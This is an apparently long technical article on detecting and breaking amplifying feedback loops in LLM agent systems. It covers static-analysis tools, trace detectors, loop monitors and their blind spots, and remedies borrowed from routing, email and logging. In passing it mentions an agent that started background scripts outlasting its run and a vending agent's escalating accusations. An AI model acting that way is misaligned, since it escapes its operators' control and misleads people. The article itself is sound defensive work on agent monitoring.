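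The notation fits systems that move in discrete steps. It doesn't cleanly describe several agents that change a shared store while each runs on its own clock. The billing client is a mild case of this problem, because it writes to the log whenever a call returns. Treating its log lines as outside observations avoids the problem here, but wouldn't work for two agents that edit one memory file at unpredictable times.

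### Recovering the map with software

Writing out every context by hand is slow in a large project. The tool in *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph from the source code of agents written with any of five common frameworks. The graph's nodes include agents, prompts, tools and memory stores. Separate sets of arrows show how the parts fit together, which part can start another, and where information can flow.

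In one example, a research agent searches the web and can hand work to a second agent, which sends email. The program attaches a shared session to the run, so information persists from one agent to the other. This shared memory is a single argument in the code, and an analysis of ordinary function calls could miss it. The graph shows it as a node with its own data arrows, which a map of returning warnings needs. Wang and colleagues applied the tool to 5,399 programs and found 238 risks of untrusted text reaching a powerful tool. Those results don't measure how well the analysis finds feedback loops, and it doesn't cover finished products such as Claude Code and OpenClaw.

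Arrows found this way show only what could happen. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) labels the links in a similar graph with names such as "may depend on". In one of its examples, a tool accepts text from the agent but replaces it with a constant before running a command. A map that recorded only what the tool receives would still show a link, even though the agent's text has no effect on the command.

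Missing arrows are just as hard to interpret. Cui's analysis of 67 projects found evidence of an input source for 41% of 23,866 operations that might affect security. The rest may have had no such source, or one the analysis couldn't trace.

Other tools map the order in which components run, instead of the text they share. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts this order from four frameworks and looks for steps that a run can reach but that have no path to an exit. It found that a group of agents set up to brainstorm in turns would never stop. That workflow was one of 18 the researchers wrote themselves, some with deliberate faults, so the test shows what the tool can detect but not how common such faults are. The basic checks take about a tenth of a second on a graph of 5,000 steps.

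The billing system would pass this check. Each cycle runs the watcher, the summariser and the planner, and then ends, so the graph of running order is a straight line. The loop exists only in the log text passed from one cycle to the next. A developer therefore needs two graphs, one showing the order in which components run and one showing what each component reads.

### How IAL-Scan finds endless loops

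A loop can run forever even if it has an exit. In the bisheng example, only the model's replies can end the loop. Hou and colleagues designed IAL-Scan to detect such loops in Python projects built with any of eight frameworks. It works in five stages.

**Program facts.** The tool reads the code and records loops and retries, calls to models and tools, updates to stored state, exits, and possible bounds. It also models each framework's behavior, because a workflow may run a step that no line of code calls directly. For bisheng, the facts include a model call, a line that adds the model's reply to the message list, and a loop that depends on that reply.

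The tool builds a dependence graph whose nodes are the facts that matter for repetition and whose arrows show execution order, calls, tool use and feedback. It records bisheng's exit but doesn't count it as a bound on repetition, because the model's output controls that exit.

The tool sets the exits aside and looks for strongly connected components (SCCs) that contain a loop. It keeps an SCC if the agent can reach it from a starting point and the loop can repeat agent actions, make costly calls or enlarge stored state. It drops common harmless loops, such as code that reads a long list page by page.

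In the bound check, the tool identifies what controls whether the loop continues, which could be a fixed rule, the model, a tool, an error or something outside the program. It then checks whether a bound limits the whole repeated path. For example, if an evaluator keeps sending work back to an agent, a limit of ten turns inside each agent run doesn't limit the number of runs.

GPT-5.5 prunes ambiguous candidate loops by reading the relevant code. It can reject a candidate, for example because the loop occurs only in a test, but it can't add new ones. The tool accepts a rejection only if the code supports it.

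Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 repositories. It found 340 candidates in 264 projects, which pruning reduced to 74 findings. Two of the researchers reviewed each finding independently, and the team confirmed 68 (92%) as real failures, in 47 projects. The six false alarms all had a bound that was hard to see in the code, such as a framework's default limit of three iterations.

At least 0.7% of the scanned projects are affected, since the tool misses some failures. All 68 failures lacked an effective bound. The largest groups were retries (17), repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents (14).

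The group of failures closest to warnings returning as inputs is "message reentry without bound", with seven cases in two projects. Hou and colleagues don't describe these cases individually or say whether any of the messages were warnings. In 19 of the 68 failures, growing messages or workflow state could also fill the context. This shows that text accumulated, but not that it made the agent more alarmed.

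To see what each stage contributes, they removed one at a time and ran the tool again on the 264 projects.

| Version of IAL-Scan | Candidates | Findings | Real failures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 340 | 74 | 68 | 6 |
| No framework models | 910 | 276 | 61 | 215 |
| No test for agent activity | 1,453 | 87 | 62 | 25 |
| No bound check | 365 | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| No filter for harmless loops | 696 | 103 | 62 | 41 |
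| No pruning by a model | 340 | 340 | 68 | 272 |

The lower counts of real failures are weak evidence. Three runs of the complete tool produced the same 340 candidates, but pruning kept 68, 64 and 60 of the real failures, so most or all of the drops in the table could come from variation in the pruning model. The candidate counts are more reliable because that part of the tool gives the same result every time. They show that the framework models and the agent-activity test remove many irrelevant loops. Removing the bound check added only 25 candidates, so most loops with good bounds must be filtered out elsewhere.

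The choice of pruning model also matters. Given the same 340 candidate loops, GPT-5.4 mini kept 136, of which only 41 were real failures, while DeepSeek V4 Pro kept 78, of which 54 were real. A team checking its own project could skip the pruning and read every candidate by hand, since the affected projects averaged only 1.3 candidates each.

Hou and colleagues also tested whether a general model could replace IAL-Scan. They gave two alternatives the same model, GPT-5.5, and three minutes per project. The coding agent Codex raised 140 alerts, which included 50 of the 68 failures, and used about 34 times as many tokens as IAL-Scan. It ran out of time or hit an error in 75 projects. Asking the model about one file at a time produced 183 alerts, which included 23 failures, but cost limits restricted this method to 12,958 of 34,634 files. The comparison favours IAL-Scan because IAL-Scan itself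 had found the 68 failures. A coding agent might do better with more time or a newer model.

Nobody has a complete list of the endless loops in these projects, so the researchers could only estimate how many IAL-Scan missed. After removing duplicates, they found 239 places in the code that the two alternatives had flagged and IAL-Scan had not. Review confirmed seven of these as real failures. Together with the 68 that IAL-Scan found, that makes at least 75, so its recall (the share of real failures it finds) is at most about 91%. Recall could be much lower, because the alternatives ran only on the 264 projects where IAL-Scan already had a candidate, and nobody checked the other 6,285 for missed failures.

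### Links and failures that a map misses

IAL-Scan would probably report nothing about the billing system. The arrows in its graph follow execution order, calls and feedback within the program, but not text that one run writes to a log and a later run reads. The schedule that restarts the three components every ten minutes would look like an ordinary background loop, which the tool tries to filter out.

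Hou and colleagues also exclude loops where only the meaning of the text would show that the agent is making no progress. Teeple's agent, which kept returning to one domain, is probably an example. Each exploration ended normally, so nothing in the program's structure would have looked wrong.

A loop limited to 50 trips is bounded, but with a gain of 1.1 it could still turn one warning into about 117. Developers can also raise a limit when it gets in the way. LangChain's troubleshooting page for LangGraph's step limit advises developers to check for an accidental cycle, but it also lets them set a higher limit for a complex graph, with 1,000 as its example. The map should therefore record any estimate of a loop's gain separately from its bound.

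Some links form only while the agent runs, because a model may choose the name of the file it writes or create new code. A map of Ash's original code would not have included the two background scripts that Ash started in the *Agents of Chaos* test. Xavier and colleagues warn that their checks no longer hold if a framework adds agents or changes the workflow during a run, unless someone checks the new graph.

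Other links pass through people. In the billing example, a customer who gets no confirmation may place the same order again, which creates an arrow from the billing client to the list of orders, the only store that was outside the SCC. A staff member who reads an alarming log and asks the agent what is wrong with billing creates another link. The question arrives as a user's message, so it looks like independent evidence.

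Outside services can also return the agent's own words. For example, the planner might email the billing company to report a problem and receive an automatic reply that quotes the email. The code shows that the agent sends email and reads an inbox, but not that the inbox may contain the agent's own warning. Developers can add such links by hand after reviewing everything the agent sends out and asking who or what might send it back. If they are unsure about a link, they can mark its arrow with a question mark until they check a trace of a real run to see whether text returns that way.

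## Detecting cycles in a running system

A trace of real runs can confirm or rule out the links that a map leaves uncertain, provided it records where each text came from. Most detectors search traces for repetition, so they can catch an agent repeating the same action but can miss a growing series of warnings. To measure growth, a developer has to count the later warnings that a warning leads to, directly or indirectly, or change the system and compare the results.

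### What a trace has to record

Tracing tools usually divide a run into spans, one for each model call, tool call or other operation. *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications* (George, Ray and colleagues, 2025) gives each span six fields: the run's ID, the span's ID, the ID of the parent span that started it, the operation, the input and the output.

The parent field shows which operation started which, but a call can also receive text from an operation that didn't start it. In the billing example, a scheduler starts the watcher at 10:15, so the scheduler is the parent. The text behind line 7 came from the planner, which wrote it nine minutes earlier in a different run. To connect the planner's run to the watcher's, the trace also needs provenance, a record of where each input's text came from.

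| Field | Entry for the watcher's call at 10:15 |
|---|---|
| Run and call | Run 2, watcher |
| Parent | Scheduler |
| Input | The watcher's instructions and lines 3, 4 and 5, exactly as sent |
| Output | Lines 6 and 7 |
| Provenance | Line 6 from line 3, line 7 from line 4 |

The recorded input should be the whole context as the model received it, because the scaffold may have shortened the history or added text. Log lines, notes and messages also need identifiers that stay the same between runs. A developer can then trace line 7 back through line 4, the first state note, line 3 and line 1. The watcher wrote both line 7 and line 3, so its output has re-entered its input.

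Listing everything in the context as a possible source will add some false loops to the trace, but it won't hide a real one. Full contexts take up a lot of space and may contain customers' data, so a developer might delete them after a few weeks and keep only the identifiers and links.

### Finding repeated work in a trace

George and colleagues at IBM wanted to detect "bad cycles", in which an agent repeats work without making progress. They built a stock-market assistant in which a supervisor passed work to a search agent and a stock agent. They asked it 525 questions under each of three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,575 runs. In 57 of those runs, the assistant either hit its step limit or kept regenerating information it already had.

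They compared four methods. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and F1 combines it with recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent pairs of operations | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Repeated sequences of operations | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Similar outputs | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| Repeated sequences, then similar outputs | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

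The pair method counted how often one operation started another and flagged any pair that was unusually frequent for that run. It raised 525 false alarms because healthy agents also make some calls often. The sequence method put the operations in time order and looked for repeated series of three or more.

The semantic method converted each output into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning, and compared the outputs of operations that had the same parent. It found 52 of the 57 bad cycles but raised 267 false alarms. Most came from daily share prices, because the price tables of two companies have similar embeddings even when the prices are very different. The hybrid method compares outputs only in runs that the sequence method has flagged, which removes many of the false alarms and saves computation.

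Given these scores, the hybrid must have raised about 79 alerts, of which 49 were correct and 30, almost four in ten, were false. Bad cycles made up 3.6% of the runs in this test. If they were rarer, precision would be lower, because there would be fewer correct alerts while healthy runs kept producing false ones. The next table assumes that the hybrid still finds 86% of bad cycles and wrongly flags 2% of healthy runs.

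| Runs with a bad cycle | Right alerts per 100,000 runs | False alerts per 100,000 runs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 3,110 | 1,900 | 62% |
| 1% | 860 | 1,960 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 86 | 1,970 | 4% |

In the last row, the operator would investigate about 24 alerts for each actual bad cycle. That may be acceptable if an investigation takes seconds and a missed cycle does serious damage, but not if every alert stops a customer's job.

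Accuracy figures obscure this problem because a detector that never raised an alert would have been right about 96% of runs. The hybrid was right about 98%, and the sequence method only 92%. George and colleagues also chose the thresholds that worked best on the runs they used for scoring, so the hybrid would probably do worse on new runs, even with the same assistant.

The hybrid is a poor fit for the billing system. Each component executes only once per run, so no sequence repeats within a run. A developer could join the runs into one long trace, but then the same sequence would recur every ten minutes by design, and even a healthy monitor's reports look much alike.

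### Entropy and the Meltdown Onset Point

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tried to detect the moment when an agent's behaviour stops making sense, which they call the Meltdown Onset Point. They calculate the entropy of the agent's last five tool calls:

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …),

where *p*₁ is the share of the five calls that used the first tool, *p*₂ the share that used the second, and so on. The onset point is the first step at which *H* is above 1.711 bits and higher than it was five steps earlier. The idea is that a confused agent will jump between tools without a plan.

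Working through the possible windows shows what this rule can detect.

| Last five calls | Entropy in bits | Above 1.711? |
|---|---|---|
| read, read, read, read, read | 0 | No |
| read, search, read, search, read | 0.97 | No |
| read, search, write, read, search | 1.52 | No |
| read, search, write, run, read | 1.92 | Yes |
| read, search, write, run, list | 2.32 | Yes |

A window of tool calls can exceed the entropy threshold only if it includes at least four different tools. An agent that calls one tool forever has an entropy of zero, so a rule that flags a rise in entropy will miss it. But a sensible agent that lists the files, reads one, searches for a function, edits it and runs the tests would get the maximum score.

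Khanal and colleagues tested ten open models with two scaffolds on 396 tasks, in 23,392 runs. With the standard scaffold, on tasks that would take a person at least two hours, the rule detected meltdowns in 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs, 13% of MiniMax M2.5's and 4% of Kimi K2.5's. It detected none in the other seven models' runs, including those of Llama 3.1 8B, which fully solved only about 8% of these tasks. DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 had the two highest scores for partial completion.

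They suggest this "paradox" arises because strong models attempt ambitious strategies that sometimes spiral, for example into calling one tool repeatedly with small changes. But under their formula, such repetition lowers entropy. A simpler explanation is that the rule mostly measures variety in tool use, and competent agents need a variety of tools for long tasks. They also ended any run in which the agent made the same call with the same arguments three times in six steps, so the most obvious loops had little time to develop.

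Duan, Shieh and colleagues report the opposite pattern in *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*. They used token probabilities to estimate how uncertain a model was about its next action. This uncertainty began to fall tens to hundreds of turns before the agent started to loop. Their detector compares recent actions with those from runs without loops and raises a warning if the recent ones are significantly more predictable. The two studies measure different things, so both could be right about their own data. But for an agent that repeats itself, a fall in uncertainty is the more plausible sign.

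### Reading the model's internal state

A detector can also use the numbers a model computes internally while it writes. In *The Cognitive Companion*, Khan and Khan (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier, on these numbers to recognise when the open model Gemma 4 E4B was looping, drifting off the subject or stuck. The probe uses the output of layer 28 of 42, averaged over the last ten tokens. It needs no extra model calls and added no measured delay. A version that asked the model to assess its own recent steps took up about 11% of the running time.

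The probe's best AUROC was 0.84. This means it gives a random degraded step a higher score than a random healthy step 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But there were only 35 examples, ten of them degraded, and the labels came from Gemma's own assessments. The result also came from layer 28, the best of four layers tested, and the other three had AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.78. A later attempt to collect data produced only three degraded examples, too few to calculate an AUROC.

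When the probe detected a problem, the system added guidance to the agent's context. With Gemma as the judge and three runs per condition, quality rose by 2.04 standard deviations on one loop-prone puzzle and fell by 0.82 on another. Khan and Khan conclude that the probe helps with loop-prone and open-ended tasks but not with structured ones. However, the average effect of zero they report for structured tasks doesn't match their results for the two individual tasks, 0 and +0.73. In some experiments, quality was as good or better even when the system never added guidance, which suggests that chance variation was large.

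They describe the work as a feasibility study, and it is best read that way. The approach is still attractive for warning loops because a probe doesn't depend on matching words, but it requires access to the model's internals, which developers using a commercial API don't normally have.

### Repetition rules in agent tools

Widely used agents rely on simpler rules. According to OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector*, the detector in this open-source coding agent is on by default and can stop a run. Together with a 2025 copy of OpenHands source code, the documentation gives five patterns:

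- the same action with the same result, four times
- the same action followed by an error, three times
- the same message from the agent three times, with no new observation in between
- two actions alternating over the last six steps
- at least ten attempts in a row to trim a context that is too long

Detection depends on what counts as "the same". According to the documentation, the detector compares an action's tool, its content and the agent's stated thought, so it could miss an agent that runs one command repeatedly but explains it differently each time. The 2025 code can also flag an agent that isn't stuck, because it treats two shell results as equal if the command and exit code match, whatever the output was. An agent that checked a slow job four times with the same command and explanation would count as stuck even if the output showed progress.

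Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line, combines three checks. According to the declarations published by Google (2025), the first counts repeated tool calls. The second splits the model's text into fixed-length pieces and reports a loop if one piece appears a set number of times and the copies are, on average, no more than five piece-lengths apart. It skips code blocks, since ordinary code is often repetitive. The third asks a model from time to time whether the conversation is going in circles, which could catch a loop whose wording changes.

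According to comments in koda_core's *loop_guard.rs*, which copies part of Gemini CLI's approach, Gemini CLI responds to consecutive identical calls by telling the model to take a step back, and stops the run only if it detects a loop again. OpenRouter's *Doom Loop Detection* describes a similar check for repeated calls, searches and phrases. Developers have to switch this check on.

Rules like these catch real failures. In *Curing the doom loop*, darklyenergized describes a coding run in which a small local model made 33 searches and read 20 files without editing anything. The detector in darkmux, the tool that managed the run, fired twice because the model had called the search tool three times in ten calls.

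Repetition detectors would probably miss the vending agent's escalation, because its messages went to different people and made different accusations. The warnings in the billing log also differ from one another. These detectors are useful against agents that run endlessly, but a developer who suspects amplification needs a test that traces cause and effect.

### Marker, injection and link-cutting tests

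A marker test shows whether an output returns as an input. The developer adds a unique, harmless string to one output and searches every later input for it. In the billing system, the developer could add "ref K7Q-294" to line 3. The string would appear in the watcher's input at 10:15, confirming the shortest loop. If the summariser copied it into the state note, it would reach the planner that way too. Using a different string in each store shows which route a text took.

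A missing marker is weaker evidence, because a summariser may drop a meaningless code while keeping the warning around it. An invented detail, such as a test order for 294 blue umbrellas, is more likely to survive rewording. A marker that returns shows that a link exists, but not that anything changed as a result, so this test doesn't measure gain.

To detect a cycle, the developer can inject a synthetic warning into a test copy of the system and count the later warnings that trace back to it. The copy must not send real emails or change real orders. Other runs should receive a neutral line of similar length as a control, because the system may raise warnings even without the synthetic one. Cerruti and colleagues used empty notices as their control.

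The average number of direct descendants, minus the average in the control runs, estimates the loop gain *R*. Counting has to continue for as long as the injected warning stays visible to any component. A single injection gives a very imprecise estimate. If the number of descendants follows a Poisson distribution and the control runs produce none, the standard error after *n* injections is √(*R*/*n*). With a true gain of 0.5, 25 injections give a standard error of 0.14, which is enough to show that the loop is below the threshold of 1. With a true gain of 1.1, about 440 injections would be needed for a standard error of 0.05, which would usually put the estimate about two standard errors above 1.

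In a link-cutting test, the developer stops one component from reading one kind of text, keeps everything else the same, and compares the number of warnings with and without the link. Replacing the text with neutral filler, as Soligo and colleagues did with Gemma's earlier replies, is better than deleting it, because deletion also shortens the context.

The difference also gives an estimate of gain. Suppose outside faults cause μ warnings an hour and the loop has a gain below 1. The total settles at μ/(1 − *R*) warnings an hour. If the cut removes every path by which warnings return, only μ remains, so

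*R* = 1 − (rate with the link cut)/(rate with the link in place).

If the system normally writes 4 warnings an hour and writes 1.5 with the link cut, *R* is about 0.63. The calculation fails if the loop is still growing or if cutting the link changes the number of real faults. For example, a planner that stops reading warnings may also stop taking precautions that were overloading the billing service.

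Khanal and colleagues made this kind of comparison by testing an agent with and without a scratchpad. The agent could save notes in the scratchpad, and the scaffold added them to every later context. On the longer tasks, the partial-completion score fell with the scratchpad for six of the ten models and stayed about the same for the other four. The largest drop was from 0.85 to 0.71, for Kimi K2.5. The grouping is imprecise, since three models lost 0.03 but only two of them were counted among the six.

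The scratchpad also used up some of the agent's steps, so feeding the notes back may not have caused the losses. A cleaner test would let the agent write notes in both conditions but feed them back in only one.

darkmux has a command for this kind of test, which runs a task twice, once with its stored warnings and lessons in the agent's instructions and once without. In the one comparison that darklyenergized reports, the outcome was the same. The stored lessons had nothing to do with the task, so the result can't show what relevant ones would do. The coding run that had failed did succeed on a second attempt with its warnings and a new lesson included, but that was a single attempt, and the lesson told the model which file to edit.

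### Estimating gain from a log

A developer can estimate gain from a log with good provenance, without running an experiment. The invented log below is from another morning, and its components respond to only some warnings. Each warning stays visible for one ten-minute cycle.

| Warning | Time | Text | Written from |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 9:05 | Order 502 timed out | A billing call |
| W2 | 9:15 | Billing failure reported at 9:05 | W1 |
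| W3 | 9:15 | Order 517 timed out | A billing call |
| W4 | 9:25 | Billing may be unreliable | W2 |
| W5 | 9:25 | Payments are degraded | W3 |
| W6 | 9:25 | Refunds postponed over billing fault | W3 |
| W7 | 9:35 | Degraded payments still unresolved | W5 |
| W8 | 9:35 | Order 530 has no address | An order record |

W7 and W8 haven't yet had a chance to cause any warnings, so they don't belong in the denominator. The other six caused five later warnings, so the gain is 5/6, or 0.83. Dividing by all eight would give 0.63 and make the loop look safer than it is. With so few warnings, the standard error is about 0.37, so the true gain could easily be above 1.

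Without the last column, the developer would have to guess the links. W5 shares no important words with W3, so a developer matching words would probably treat W5 as a new fault, and the estimate would fall to 4/6, or 0.67. Paraphrase usually lowers the estimate, because each link it hides removes a descendant from the count.

Warnings that share a cause can push the estimate up. W1 and W3 both report real timeouts, perhaps from the same outage. A program that linked warnings by subject and time could record W3 as a descendant of W1, which would raise the estimate to 6/6, or 1. Even with perfect records, a warning written from both an old warning and a new failure is hard to classify, because the watcher might have written it without the old warning. The only way to find out is to cut the link and see whether the watcher still writes the warning.

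Statisticians have a method that uses only the times of events. In a self-exciting model, or Hawkes process, each event temporarily raises the chance of more:

rate at time *t* = μ + *R* × [*g*(*t* − *t*₁) + *g*(*t* − *t*₂) + …].

Here *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on are the times of past warnings, *R* is again the loop gain, and *g*, which has a total area of 1, describes how a warning's influence is spread over time. A program finds the μ, *R* and *g* that make the recorded times most probable. Seismologists use these models for earthquakes, which can set off aftershocks.

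The method avoids the problem of paraphrase but is especially vulnerable to common causes. If a nightly backup slows the billing service for an hour, the warnings will come in a cluster, and a model with a constant μ will attribute much of that cluster to earlier warnings. The developer would need to let μ vary with known events such as backups and busy periods. Because the billing system's components run every ten minutes, it would be simpler to predict the number of warnings in each ten-minute interval from the number in the previous one. A limited search found no published case of anyone fitting such a model to an agent's warnings, so its accuracy there is unknown.

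### When a detector reads its own alerts

A detector that writes its alerts into the log it reads becomes part of the loop. In the original billing example, the watcher writes four warnings at 10:25. Suppose a detector adds an alert to the same log whenever it counts four or more warnings in the last ten minutes. The watcher will report that alert as another fault at 10:35, and the detector will count the watcher's report.

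Text-matching nudges carry a similar risk. captain-hook is a tool for adding automatic checks to Claude Code. Its *How It Works* shows that Claude Code gives captain-hook the location of the session's transcript. A check can then score recent messages for signs of trouble. If the score is high enough, the check sends a nudge, which is text shown to Claude.

In an example from captain-hook's *Primitives*, "let me try again" scores two points and "retry" scores one. Three points in the last ten messages trigger a nudge that begins "Stop retrying". The nudge contains "retry", so if captain-hook scored its own messages, three nudges within ten messages would trigger a fourth, even if Claude had stopped retrying.

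That probably doesn't happen directly, because the same page says nudges have automatic "echo suppression", and captain-hook's *Failure Recovery* says the patterns match the agent's narration. But Claude may answer, "You're right, I'll stop retrying." A filter that removes only captain-hook's text would leave that reply in, and the promise to stop would score the same as another attempt.

The *Failure Recovery* example has a higher threshold of four points. "Retrying" scores one and "same error" scores two, so a reply like "I'll stop retrying, since it's the same error" would score three, below the threshold. The example also limits this nudge to one per session, which prevents a loop whatever Claude says. A second nudge counts failed tool calls instead of words, so talking about failures can't trigger it.

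OpenHands avoids the direct loop because its detector reads the agent's history, while its alerts go to the program's own logger. AG2, another toolkit for building agents, has a *LoopDetector* that watches tool-call events and produces alerts as a separate kind of event. Either design could still form a loop if a scaffold copied the alerts into the agent's context, because the agent could respond with more tool calls, which the detector would then count.

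darkmux returns its detector's alerts on purpose. It stores them as "cautions" and includes them in the instructions for later tasks. To avoid presenting old cautions as current, it records a fingerprint of the file involved when the detector fires, and gives the caution a lower rank if the file has changed since. That works when somebody fixes the problem by editing the file. If the agent searches endlessly and edits nothing, the fingerprint still matches and the caution still counts as current. A developer can check whether such cautions cause new ones by putting a marker in one and looking for it in the inputs of later runs that set off the detector.

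## Ways to break a loop and what each costs

Once a test shows that warnings return as inputs, the developer has to decide where to break the loop. Every remedy removes or delays some text, so it can also lose a warning about a real fault. In the billing example, each warning leads to two more, and a remedy ends the loop only if it brings that number below one. Designers of email, routing and logging software dealt with similar loops long before LLM agents existed, and their documentation shows where the simple remedies fail.

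### Keeping a component's output out of its input

The most direct fix is to stop a component from reading its own output. But if the watcher skips its own warnings, the gain falls only from 2 to 1, because the longer loop through the planner's reasons remains.

The same problem occurs in network routing. Under the Routing Information Protocol (RIP), each router sends its neighbours its estimated distance to each network. *RIP Version 2* (Malkin, 1998) gives an example in which router B reaches a network through router D, and the link from B to D fails. B's neighbours A and C still advertise their old routes through B, and B adopts one of them. The three routers then pass the false route around, adding to its length each time, until a slow but real link looks shorter.

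The split horizon rule prevents the simplest version of this loop by stopping a router from advertising a route to the neighbour it learned the route from. But Malkin points out that three routers can still form a loop, with A relying on B, B on C and C on A. That loop ends only when the distance reaches 16, which RIP treats as unreachable. In the billing system, the planner could withhold from the watcher anything it had learned from the watcher. But the planner also learns of the watcher's warnings through the summariser's note, and split horizon would let it send those back.

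In a stronger version, called poisoned reverse, the router includes the route in its messages to that neighbour but marks it as unreachable. This breaks a two-router loop at once but makes messages longer. A scaffold could similarly return a warning with the note "This repeats your own report and contains no new observation." A router has to act on that mark, but a model may still be influenced by text it can identify as wrong, as Cheng and colleagues found with faulty drafts, so leaving the text out is safer.

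GitHub, which hosts software projects, excludes more. Its users can set up workflows, which are automated jobs that start when an event occurs in a project. According to GitHub's *Triggering a workflow*, most events that a workflow causes with its standard credential, GITHUB_TOKEN, don't start new workflows. This rule applies to every workflow, so it also blocks loops that pass through several.

It can also block useful work. In *Action that opens a PR not trigger another workflow*, a user's workflow opened a pull request (a proposed code change), but the second workflow meant to run on it never started. The user suspected the token. Under GitHub's current rule, such runs wait for a person's approval, but a developer can use a different credential to start them automatically. A scaffold can similarly attach an identity that the model can't change. But GitHub workflows start in response to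 events, while the watcher runs on a schedule and reads whatever is in the log, so the scaffold would also have to filter the log.

A component that can't read its own warnings still needs somewhere to report its failures. Fluentd's *Logging* describes how Fluentd, a program that collects logs from other programs, tags its own messages and can send them by a separate route. In the code for *Fluent::FluentLogEventRouter*, if Fluentd can't forward one of these messages, it logs the error without turning it into another message to forward. The watcher could likewise report its own crashes to a file that only people read.

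All these rules depend on recognising the source. Red Hat's logging software excluded its collector's files by name. When its developers renamed the collector without updating the rule, the collector began reading its own logs, according to Red Hat's *The collector logs should be excluded in fluent.conf*. A later Red Hat report, *Infra container input types do not exclude infra logging*, describes a similar gap for another type of input. A scaffold should therefore identify components by permanent IDs and apply the exclusion to every route into the reader.

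### Labels that stay with the text

Two people's out-of-office programs can answer each other indefinitely. Moore (2004), in *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*, proposes that each automatic reply contain an Auto-Submitted field in its header, the part of an email meant mainly for software. Other programs should not reply to a message if that field has any value except "no". Moore also warns against relying on "Auto:" in the subject line to detect automatic replies, because that label is there to help people.

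Email labels work only if the sending program adds them. Martin (2015), who scanned about 100,000 emails with a detector for automatic mail, reports that reliable detection is "not always easy". A scaffold can add the label itself because it stores every component's output. However, a summariser turns several lines into a new text, which doesn't keep their labels the way an email forwarded intact keeps its header. The scaffold then has to copy the sources of all those lines to the summary.

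*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, recommends recording a memory's source, when it was written, how it was later used and any event that invalidated it. It also argues that developers should assign different levels of trust to observations, a model's reflections and messages from other agents. The survey calls this area underdeveloped, so developers will probably have to build much of this themselves.

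With sources attached, a reader can count each observation once. *MemCo* (2026), a shared memory for agents, uses a similar rule when deciding whether to promote a record to global use. It counts repeated occurrences of a record within one episode as at most one vote for or against it. If an agent reread a warning about a single timeout in three episodes, this rule would still give the warning three votes, so warnings need to be counted by original observation.

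In the billing example, the planner would count line 1 once and take one precaution. Every reader has to apply the rule, because if only the planner did, the watcher would keep repeating lines 6 and 7 and still write two warnings every cycle.

Relying on an instruction to count each source once is risky. In tests by Shao and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed it exactly and became less accurate when the reports were independent. GPT-6 Luna followed it in only 165 of 744 such cases, yet its estimates improved on average. Checking that a model follows the instruction therefore doesn't show whether the instruction helps. A developer can test that by comparing the model's estimates with and without the instruction on cases with known outcomes.

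### Separate stores for observations and interpretations

The scaffold can put results from the billing service in one store and the components' inferences from them in another. If the watcher reads only the first store, at 10:15 it finds the accepted batch (line 5) and writes nothing. This reduces the gain through text to zero without relying on a model to follow an instruction.

Some lines mix facts with interpretation and have to be split. According to line 4, the planner cut batches to 25 orders because billing may be unreliable. The watcher may need the new batch size, but the reason is an interpretation. Code could record "batch size changed from 50 to 25" as an observation and put the reason in a file for people.

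The watcher originally read the planner's lines because the planner can fail too. Code can still report the planner's failed tool calls as observations, but the watcher would miss a fault that shows only in the planner's reasoning, such as a plan to charge a customer twice, until the planner acted on it. Separate stores also can't stop the extra calls that precautions add from causing real timeouts. Recording the current settings next to each result would at least show when the timeouts began.

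### Cooldowns and merging

A cooldown is a period after a warning in which a component may not repeat it. For out-of-office replies, Moore recommends sending the same reply to the same person at most once every seven days. If two auto-reply programs start answering each other, each sends one reply and then stops. The exchange doesn't resume when the cooldown ends, because neither program has a new message to answer.

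A cooldown stops a warning loop only if it lasts longer than the warning stays visible, because a warning that is still visible when the cooldown ends can trigger another. In the billing system, a one-hour cooldown would work because old lines drop out of view after ten minutes. A five-minute cooldown would change nothing because the watcher runs only every ten minutes. If a memory file kept the warning for a day, a one-hour cooldown would only limit the repeats to one an hour.

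The developer also has to decide which warnings count as the same. Fluentd has a setting that suppresses a repeated message for a chosen time. That setting couldn't suppress several different messages produced in turn by the same action, so Fluentd added a second setting for them. Neither would help much with paraphrased warnings. A cooldown on all billing warnings would catch the paraphrases, but it could delay a warning about a second, unrelated billing fault by up to an hour. Letting a warning through whenever it has a new source avoids that delay, as long as the scaffold records sources correctly.

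Moore also recommends sending each automatic reply to only one recipient, to limit "sorcerer's apprentice mode", in which one message triggers several others and each of those triggers more. The equivalent for the watcher is to write one combined warning per cycle. This would keep the warnings from multiplying, but the loop would continue.

Merging duplicate warnings can stop their number from growing but let their severity rise instead. If every duplicate raises the severity of the original, one timeout can become a critical alarm. A merged record should contain the times of the first and latest observations and the number of distinct observations, and only a new observation should raise its severity.

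### Measuring again before repeating a warning

Before repeating a warning, the watcher could check whether the fault still exists. Line 5 shows that the billing service had just accepted a batch, so the watcher could have checked this without making a test call. When there is no recent traffic, it would need to make one.

The check has to reach the billing service, because checking stored text only confirms what the agent already believes. *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson, 2026) describes an agent whose scaffold verifies each step and ignores the model's own report of success. But about 90% of the conditions it verifies fit simple patterns, such as whether the agent's store contains a value with a certain name. In one run, the agent looked up the speed of light instead of a marathon runner's pace, but the wrong value still filled the slot,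 and the agent went on to give a final answer.

One successful check is also weak evidence against an intermittent fault. If a fifth of calls fail at random, a single call succeeds 80% of the time, and five in a row succeed about a third of the time. The chance of missing the fault drops below 5% only after 14 successful calls in a row. The watcher should therefore use the failure rate over many recent calls, which delays the all-clear.

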